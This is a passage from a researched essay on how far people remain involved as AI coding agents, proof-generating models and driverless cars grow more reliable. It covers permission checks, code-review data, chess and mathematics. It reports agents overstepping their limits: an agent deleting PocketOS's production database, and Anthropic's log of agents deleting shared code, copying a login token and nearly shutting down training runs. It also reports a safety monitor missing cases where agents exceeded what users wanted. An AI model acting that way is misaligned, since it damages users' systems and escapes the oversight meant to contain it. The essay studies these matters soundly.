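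In Anthropic's first tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily allowed the agent to overwrite the project's history. Judging what the user has permitted is the part of the job that depends least on technical skill.

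Anthropic later compared auto mode with 1,053 professional testers it hired to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline looks like automation complacency, although the testers may also have been tired.

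Anthropic's figures are detailed enough to work out how the two kinds of check overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where the automated check failed. The experiment strongly supports removing the person from this kind of routine approval.

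The experiment is weaker evidence about people protecting their own work, since the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The commands were also dangerous whatever the user wanted, so the testers couldn't benefit from knowing the user's intent. A real user knows best whether "clean up" included the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on.

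Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm in ordinary use. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in auto mode, since it found that auto mode users at companies produced about 25% more code changes.

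On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. Usage records from before and after the change are hard to compare, because many of the people who now let the agent run without approval may just have kept the default.

When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans may have been sound, since a user may reject a plan because she wants more detail or has changed her mind. But the rejections show that people who hardly ever refuse a command still help decide what the agent should do.

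### Who makes which decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar division of labour in a much larger sample, about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the important decisions and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and when the work was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

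The agent did more work per message for people who knew more about the task, averaging about five actions for novices and about twelve for experts. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if it met the user's aim and left firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. Novices reached that standard in 15% of sessions, and people with intermediate or greater expertise in 28% to 33%. The gap remained when Anthropic compared only sessions with similar tasks, values, dates and types of user.

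Knowing the problem mattered more than knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified successes 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. An accountant who knows when the books close could therefore direct a billing agent nearly as successfully as a programmer.

These results may exaggerate the value of expertise. The AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. If Claude misunderstood little and the work went well, the user may have looked more expert than she was. Some verified successes probably also contained undetected errors.

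The sample covers only interactive sessions, which is a more serious limit for the question of withdrawal. Anthropic says the non-interactive use it left out makes up a substantial share of activity. If the billing company moved half its changes to an agent that runs overnight without messages, those changes would disappear from the sample. People might still make 70% of the planning decisions in the remaining sessions but a much smaller share of all planning decisions.

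The share of sessions in the sample devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, which suggests less need for correction. People spent more of their sessions running software, analysing data and writing documents instead.

### Records from OpenAI and Google

Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures are among the clearest signs that people are becoming less involved, because one company used the same kind of measure over seven months. However, OpenAI only estimated how long the tasks would take a person, and its researchers may have given the agents different work in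 October than in March.

Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. OpenAI estimated the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A manager who saw only the average might give the agents too little freedom in monitoring and too much in writing code.

Over the six months to September, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. This figure doesn't measure what the interventions achieved, since rescuing an experiment from a fatal mistake and telling the agent to hurry up would each count as one intervention.

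OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy systems. But the agents have reduced some collaboration between people. Fortune (2026) reports that several teams at OpenAI stopped holding office hours where they helped researchers with technical problems, because agents now do much of that work. Researchers probably get answers faster, but junior staff may lose some chances to learn from colleagues, which code review also gives them.

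The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code by the spring of 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and that developers reviewed it. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how far people have withdrawn from the work. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that some parts of AI research were becoming automated, "but humans remain involved".

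The 88% figure is easy to overinterpret because it counts a person as steering a change whether they write a two-sentence instruction or correct the agent ten times. If most of those changes were like the manager's billing request, people would be doing little of the work but still deciding what it was for. Progress since the figure was measured could also have lowered it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. AI could help that much even if a person still steered nearly every change.

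### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of what happens to code review comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which becomes part of the product when somebody merges it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

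The company reached that point in ten months. The average active developer made 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The typical pull request also nearly doubled in size, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5, though other methods gave smaller effects.

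The number of developers who reviewed code grew by only half while the number of pull requests tripled. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

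Nearly all of the decline was in reviews with comments. People's share of the review work fell, but they reviewed more code in total than before. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, the number that received any human review by about 2.4, and the number with a written comment by about 1.7. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

Human review became rarer and less thorough, but the usual signs of trouble did not increase. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. This is modest evidence that a company can review less without an obvious loss of quality. However, the setting favoured AI, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains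 were largest.

### What reverts miss

People revert a change only if they notice that it was bad and decide that undoing it is the best repair. A programmer will probably revert the billing agent's new code if it crashes on its first morning. But if the code charges a few customers twice each December, nobody may notice for months. By then other code may depend on the change, and the programmer will correct it instead of reverting it.

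The revert rate can stay the same while quality gets worse. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty, and programmers notice and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4% but programmers notice and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1%, while the share of all changes that are faulty and stay in the product triples from 1% to 3%. Less human review could cause this combination, because people who read less code notice fewer faults.

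He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They found one possible warning sign. At the level of AI use the company reached in April 2026, they estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that developers finally had time for, or new ones that AI introduced. They couldn't tell which without the company's list of reported bugs. Their results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but can't rule out a slow decline.

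To settle the question, the company could choose at random which changes people review, then months later have experts closely examine a random sample of merged changes, half of them reviewed by a person and half not. Without random assignment, people would probably review the riskiest changes, which would make human review look less effective than it was.

### A queue at review

AI-authored pull requests at the company took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same developer's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes the same problem there, where the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. This shift follows from Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law.

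This bottleneck shows only that more work arrives than people can review, although some people cite it as proof that human judgement has become more important. Passengers queue at an airport checkpoint whether or not the screeners catch any weapons. In the break-even model, the billing company can learn about the cost of a review from the length of the programmer's queue, but not about how many serious errors she catches. A long queue is as much a reason to hire more reviewers as to automate review.

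Public projects show a similar but uneven shift away from human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, a rate that had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, so a few very active people may account for it.

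Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, to below 30%. These contributors already received less review than others before the decline. The paper could identify AI only where it left a trace, which was in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period, so the group it treats as human must include some AI-written code.

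Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Human review could be holding back releases. Teams might also be putting more changes into each release, or spending their time on code that few people want. If the main obstacle is the time people take to approve finished work, removing them would increase releases. If it is deciding what would be useful, a person with good judgement would help more than a faster agent. The gap between 180% and 30% is compatible with both explanations, so it can't settle whether reliable agents would make human collaboration unnecessary.

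### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS, which held the live records the business ran on. Opponents of unsupervised agents can cite the incident as a warning, because an agent in ordinary commercial use had enough access to destroy the database, and neither a person nor an automatic safeguard stopped it in time.

The incident can't show how often agents do this. A deletion would produce the same headline whether it happened once in 1,000 jobs or once in 100 million. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many jobs agents had done with similar access, including the uneventful ones nobody reported. A rise in reported incidents might mean that agents have become more dangerous, that more companies are using them, or that journalists have become more interested.

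It also can't show that a human approver would have saved the database. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command when one appeared among routine requests. An attentive engineer might have stopped the deletion, but so might denying the agent's account permission to delete anything. A backup that the agent couldn't reach would have limited the damage even if everyone had missed the command. These are all reasons to restrict what agents can do, but only the engineer's review requires a person to take part in the work.

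Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar behaviour, including near misses. Its agents have deleted shared versions of code after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Auto mode stopped another agent that was about to shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training runs. Such a log is more informative than news reports if the company also records how many jobs ran without trouble and what checks were in place. The company can then compare safeguards before one fails completely.

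Incident reports also overrepresent dramatic failures. A missing database is obvious within minutes, while the billing agent's double charges might never appear in the news or the company's own records. Companies that rely on these reports could therefore guard against deletions better than against silent errors. Still, a single incident can justify a cheap safeguard. If losing the database would cost the billing company $1,000,000 and a reliable automatic check costs one cent per deletion command, the check pays for itself if it prevents more than one such loss per 100 million commands.

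### How developers describe collaboration

Surveys can reveal reasons people stay involved that usage records miss. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) began with the writings of four prominent programmers who had adopted agents early. In 2025 these programmers let agents suggest options, explore code and do much of the implementation, but made the final decisions themselves about what the software was for, what limits it had to stay within and how its main parts fitted together.

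Ververs and colleagues then surveyed developers in 2026. Agents still mostly had supporting roles and people remained accountable, but agents took part in much more of the work. When developers described ideal collaboration, they most often divided the work into steps for people, steps for agents and steps for both. Some described a broader idea covering the whole process of making software. Others gave personal preferences without an engineering reason. The researchers describe their study as exploratory and don't claim that the answers represent developers in general.

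Those personal preferences affect how we should interpret the usage records. One billing programmer might read every change because she answers to the auditors, and another because he enjoys reading code. Both would appear in the records as human review. The company would need some other form of accountability before it could stop her reviews, but it could stop his without affecting the product. He might still reasonably object to losing the part of the job he likes.

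Ververs and colleagues expect developers to keep redefining their roles as agents change, and they warn that different ideas of collaboration could cause conflict within teams. For example, a programmer who sees the agent as a design partner may want to discuss its proposals, while her colleague wants a finished code change. A more reliable agent won't settle that disagreement, because the two want different things from their work.

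### What workers want and experts expect

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations how much human involvement they wanted in their own tasks. The five-level scale ran from the agent doing the whole task alone to human involvement being essential. In 45% of the occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership. Workers welcomed automation of about 46% of the tasks, often because it would free them for more valuable work. They generally wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered technically necessary.

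That last difference is between what people want and what the work requires. An accountant may want an equal partnership because she enjoys her job, fears losing it or distrusts the agent. Better agents could remove the distrust but would make the fear worse. Her answer is a good reason to consult her about how the company introduces agents, since it will affect her, but it is weak evidence that her accounts would contain more errors without her. The experts' ratings are better evidence of what the work requires, but they were opinions about the technology of 2025, and agents have improved greatly since.

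In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The institute polled them in April and May 2026, before several of the year's largest advances.

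This milestone is demanding because it covers every occupation. AI could surpass the best programmers, accountants and translators by 2030 and still miss it for decades because of a single occupation, such as one that depends heavily on personal trust. A median of 2050 is therefore compatible with Amodei's forecast of a very brief centaur phase in software engineering. It also gives a programmer little reason to expect her own job to last that long.

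Reaching the milestone wouldn't by itself end collaboration either, since the company's owners could still decide which customers deserve a refund after every accountant had left. But companies may remove people long before 2050. The company that He and colleagues studied had already begun removing them from code review.

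## Three case histories: chess, mathematics and driverless cars

In a few fields, machines have become so reliable that people no longer do some of the work. The histories of these fields can show that such a change is possible and which human roles remained afterward, but not how often it will happen elsewhere. Chess, mathematics and driverless cars are well-known examples because machines did well in them, and three fields where automation disappointed would give a different impression.

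### Chess teams of people and computers

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later he tried playing with a computer's help. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* describes the six-game match he played in León, Spain, in June 1998. Kasparov and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, each had a chess program and a database of millions of games.

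A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but with them they tied, and Kasparov won only in a five-minute playoff, in which neither had time to use his laptop. The chess column of The Independent called the match "utterly futile". The computers may have narrowed the gap between the players, though ten games are too few to be sure. Both players had a computer in León, so the match couldn't show whether a person with a computer plays better than a computer alone.

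"Freestyle" tournaments came closer to testing that, because people, computers and any mixture of the two could compete. A series of eight ran from 2005 to 2008. In the first, three grandmasters with computers and human helpers knocked out every opponent that relied mainly on a computer except an outsider called ZackS, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*. ZackS turned out to be two American amateurs, so skill at running several programs and comparing their suggestions may have mattered more than chess skill. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reports that in a poll around the time of a later event, many players wanted slower games, mainly because these might give people a better chance to contribute. Some of them evidently suspected that the computers were contributing more than the people at normal speed.

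### Whether the teams stayed ahead for 15 to 20 years

People who compare other work with chess, as Amodei did with software, often say that human-computer teams stayed ahead of computers for 15 to 20 years. If that period began with Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the teams would have lost their lead between 2012 and 2017.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by freestyle teams with 849 by computers alone in the same years, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. The teams chose that program's top-rated move more often, and they produced 85 of the 100 best performances on that measure, when an even contest would have given them about 50. But they did slightly worse than the computers on the average size of their errors. Some of the computers also had more thinking time than the teams. About ten years after Deep Blue, then, the teams' lead was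 small enough to depend on the measure used.

Teams could still win tournaments after that. In 2014, 30 entrants played one another over two months, and a team led by Anson Williams of England finished a point ahead, according to The Week in Chess' *intagrand wins the freestyle battle 2014* (2014). But Williams may have won through better hardware or preparation. To isolate his contribution, the organisers would have had to enter the same programs on the same machines without him.

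People kept an advantage longest in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and the international federation lets them use any program. In 2017 Jon Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move he had prepared in advance. The move seemed to lose a piece, both at first glance and when a program searched only a few moves ahead. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed".

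A few years later, neural-network programs had removed most such opportunities. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with two more wins than losses (+2), and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with +12. Edwards writes that strong events now regularly end without a win. In the forum discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one player recalled a tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game.

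Edwards thought people might still have a chance in very long manoeuvres. In one game of the final, he spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance a pawn one square. The next step of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game was drawn.

The draws don't prove that people never improve a program's moves, because if chess is a draw with good play on both sides, a slightly better move may not change the result. But an improvement that leaves the game drawn doesn't help a player who wants to win.

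The figure of 15 to 20 years is therefore about right for correspondence chess, where a person could still find a winning idea 20 years after Deep Blue. In faster games, the teams' advantage was doubtful after about ten years. The figure describes people who had days to think about each move, which matters to anyone using it to predict how long programmers will remain useful.

### Why chess is the best case for the claim

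The rules of chess define winning, and both players accept the result, so nobody has to clarify the goal. Each game takes so few resources that a program can play millions of them, which lets its developers measure small improvements precisely. The worst result of a blunder is a lost game. Once programs found better moves than people, a human partner had little left to do.

Even so, people decide the purpose of the game. In 2023 the correspondence chess federation considered a new tiebreak rule to encourage more competitive play, because so many games were ending in draws. Millions of people also still play without a computer because they want to play, and they have no reason to stop if programs become more reliable.

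Edwards sees correspondence chess as an early warning, and he expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade. The comparison is convincing for the parts of their work that, like chess, have a settled aim and an undisputed result. Adding up a year's invoices is work of that kind, but an accountant who advises a client on how much risk to take has to find out what the client wants.

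### Mathematics from a single prompt

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

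One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are too hard even to approximate well. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years.

*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the model solved fewer than 10% of the roughly 4,000 problems it received. A billing agent that failed nine times in ten would be useless. In mathematics, a failed attempt wastes some computing but does no further harm if a person or a program can tell it from a proof. A field with a reliable way to check proofs can therefore do without human help in finding them long before the agent is reliable.

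OpenAI's own checks missed some errors. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for frontier mathematics. About 45% of the manuscripts, but none of the three withdrawn, came with code for a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

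### What mathematicians still did in November

On 23 November, three computer scientists posted a solution to another famous problem, how to find a minimum spanning tree quickly. This is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Researchers already had one method that took time proportional to the size of the network but relied on random choices, and another that avoided them but was very slightly slower. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, gave the first method that takes time proportional to the size of the network without random choices.

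They wrote that the AI model 6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). They verified the work themselves, then simplified and clarified it.

Other papers from the same month describe larger human contributions. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the first version of an algorithm and a proof that a related problem is hard. The researchers simplified both and took full responsibility for the results. For *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026), a research team had already shown that a network contains nearly a target number of spanning trees with useful properties. GPT-6 Astra suggested that the full number was possible and outlined an approach. The team then built a substantially different proof.

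*Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) concerns the shortest network joining a set of points. People led the work throughout. They began with their own proof and asked a model to extend it to a harder setting, then to another. The model worked out details, found useful earlier theorems and drafted one of the arguments, which they rewrote completely.

These are the researchers' own accounts of who did what. Nobody gave the same model the same problems to work on alone, so the papers can't show whether it would have found the extensions unprompted or how much the human contributions improved the results.

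The three tasks that Khanna and his co-authors kept for themselves may not stay with people equally long. Proof checkers can take over much of the verification. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can check their own papers this way. AI may also get better at simplifying and explaining. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better citations and exposition in future releases.

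The new proofs in OpenAI's release need improvement. Aaronson recounts that Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games manuscript without AI help and had to ask a model to assemble one claim from pieces scattered across the paper. At the time, almost no human had understood any of the new proofs. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

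Whether anyone has to understand a correct proof depends on what mathematics is for. Aaronson argues that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in a proof could use them for other things, some of them practical. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. Someone who expects collaboration to end would accept that exception, but a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true would not, because an AI model can't understand it for her.

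Some mathematicians also objected to the release itself. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested the unexpected formulas he sent. People had posed the problems and wanted them solved, but the association was disputing who should decide how to solve them, which a correct proof doesn't settle.

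### What a proof checker leaves to people

The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean, a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. If Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to read it to know that the statement follows from the definitions, though there is a small risk that a bug in Lean let an error through. Somebody still has to check that the statement means what people think it means.

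Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A careless author might write that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

This line is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement.

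People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the billing company demands a proof that new code never alters a closed invoice, but the formal definition of "closed" accidentally fits no invoice. The statement is then true whatever the code does. Lean accepts the proof, but the code can still rewrite last year's accounts. The error is now in the specification instead of the program, and it is just as easy to miss.

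Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have believed that Lean had checked the main theorem.

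Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena reported that many of the papers still lacked some necessary tests, though it expected them to pass.

Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking a proof, but it can still take a lot. The company Axiom used AI to produce a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large branch of algebra. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but a reviewer only has to read the definitions that matter, which take up about 5,600 lines, and none of the proof. Even so, Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list.

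The proof itself is the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That reasoning works for a famous theorem whose content experts already know, but it would not help with the mistaken definition of a closed invoice, which makes the statement easier to prove.

AI can also compare a formal statement with an ordinary one, and for a published conjecture it may soon do so better than people. The comparison is harder when the definition is new and only its author knows what she meant. Experts who build Lean's main library also worry about speed. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

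### Driverless cars and a prediction from 2015

In 2015 David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that full autonomy was an old idea and that the real frontier was collaboration. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, he predicted that fully autonomous cars would find a place in niches such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, where conditions are controlled and change little. Elsewhere, he argued, people should stay in the car. He said there was no evidence that removing human judgement would make driving safer, because people constantly prevent accidents with small corrections that nobody hears about.

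Mindell's book described 30 to 40 autonomous systems, including spacecraft, submersibles and drones, and human judgement had tempered the autonomy in every one. He argued that the most automated machine need not be the most advanced, noting that NASA's Apollo spacecraft used more advanced computers than their Soviet rivals and also gave the astronauts more to do.

Waymo has proved him wrong on city streets. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

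Waymo did that analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to its own roads and conditions. But the difference is large, so a modest error in the matching wouldn't reverse it. The record is weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer. The United States has about one traffic death for every 80 million miles driven, so average drivers would cause only three or four deaths over Waymo's whole distance. Even a record with no deaths would leave a lot of uncertainty about how much the cars reduce the risk of death.

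Waymo hasn't removed people completely. When a car is unsure what to do, such as how to get past an obstruction, it can ask remote staff for advice while it keeps driving itself. Like the agent that Tang and colleagues tested, the car decides when to ask, so it won't get help if it confidently misreads a situation.

How much human work is left depends on how many cars each of these employees can look after. If one person could look after 50 cars, the company would need about a fiftieth as many people on shift as a taxi firm with one driver per car. But it would still need enough people for the worst hour of the year, such as when a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights and hundreds of cars need help at once.

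In November, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The cars kept running on city streets.

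This episode supports part of Mindell's argument. He said that full autonomy assumes engineers understand the task and its surroundings before the trip begins, and that people on the spot notice things hard to foresee. An attentive driver would probably have recognised the closure. He also warned that the scale of car use would magnify even tiny flaws, and several cars did make the same mistake at the same closure.

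It doesn't show that a person in every car would have made the service safer overall. A supervising driver might have grown complacent, and Waymo's cars have a better crash record than human drivers. Regulators and managers withdrew the whole fleet from one type of road while leaving it on others, and they could do this without a passenger or remote employee catching the mistake in time. Mindell was right that people would still be needed, but wrong that most of them would have to be in the car.

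### The three fields and ordinary work

People lost different jobs in the three fields, and the differences mostly follow from how the work is set up.

| | Chess | Mathematical proof | Driverless taxis | Office and software work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the goal fixed? | Yes | Yes, once people agree on the statement | Mostly, apart from unusual situations | Often only in part |
| Is checking cheap? | Yes | Yes for formal proofs, less so for their statements | No, it takes many millions of miles | Cheap where tests apply, expensive elsewhere |
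| Are errors visible? | A loss is obvious | Often not, without a proof checker | Crashes are, near misses less so | Many are silent |
| Are errors reversible? | Yes, in the next game | Usually, by a correction | Injuries and deaths are not | Usually, at a cost |
| Who bears the loss? | The player | Authors and people who rely on the result | Passengers and other road users | Often customers or colleagues |

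Easy checking mainly affects how reliable the agent itself has to be. OpenAI's model could fail at nine problems in ten because failed proofs could be found and discarded before publication. Each Waymo car has to get nearly every manoeuvre right the first time, because nobody can undo a bad turn once the car has made it.

How much say other people should have in the use of an AI system depends partly on who bears the loss when it fails. A chess player can risk his own game on a program without asking anyone. A driverless car can injure pedestrians who never agreed to share the road with it, which is a good reason for a public authority to decide where the cars may go, even when their average record is excellent.

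Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, doubted that success in mathematics would carry over to other work. He wrote that the model might be a step towards general intelligence, or it might take advantage of a field where software can verify answers. People have since learned more about its failure rate, but his question about other fields is still a good one. If the model succeeded because its answers were easy to check, it will help least in work where results are hard to check.

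Some software work closely resembles mathematics. Suppose the billing company wants to move an old program to a new language without changing what it does. The old program defines the right answer, and a computer can compare the two programs' results on millions of past invoices before any customer is affected. The programmers could stop reading that code much sooner than most other code, though the comparison would miss errors in any case those invoices don't include.

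The billing rule for customers who switch plans is less like chess, because the manager has to choose between refunds and credits before software can check the arithmetic. But the company can pay back a double charge, so a billing error does less lasting harm than a car hitting someone.

Other office work is hard to check. A manager who asks an agent which of two employees to promote may never learn whether the other would have done better. She can infer very little about the quality of that advice from the agent's good record on invoices, and the employee passed over can't get the lost years back.
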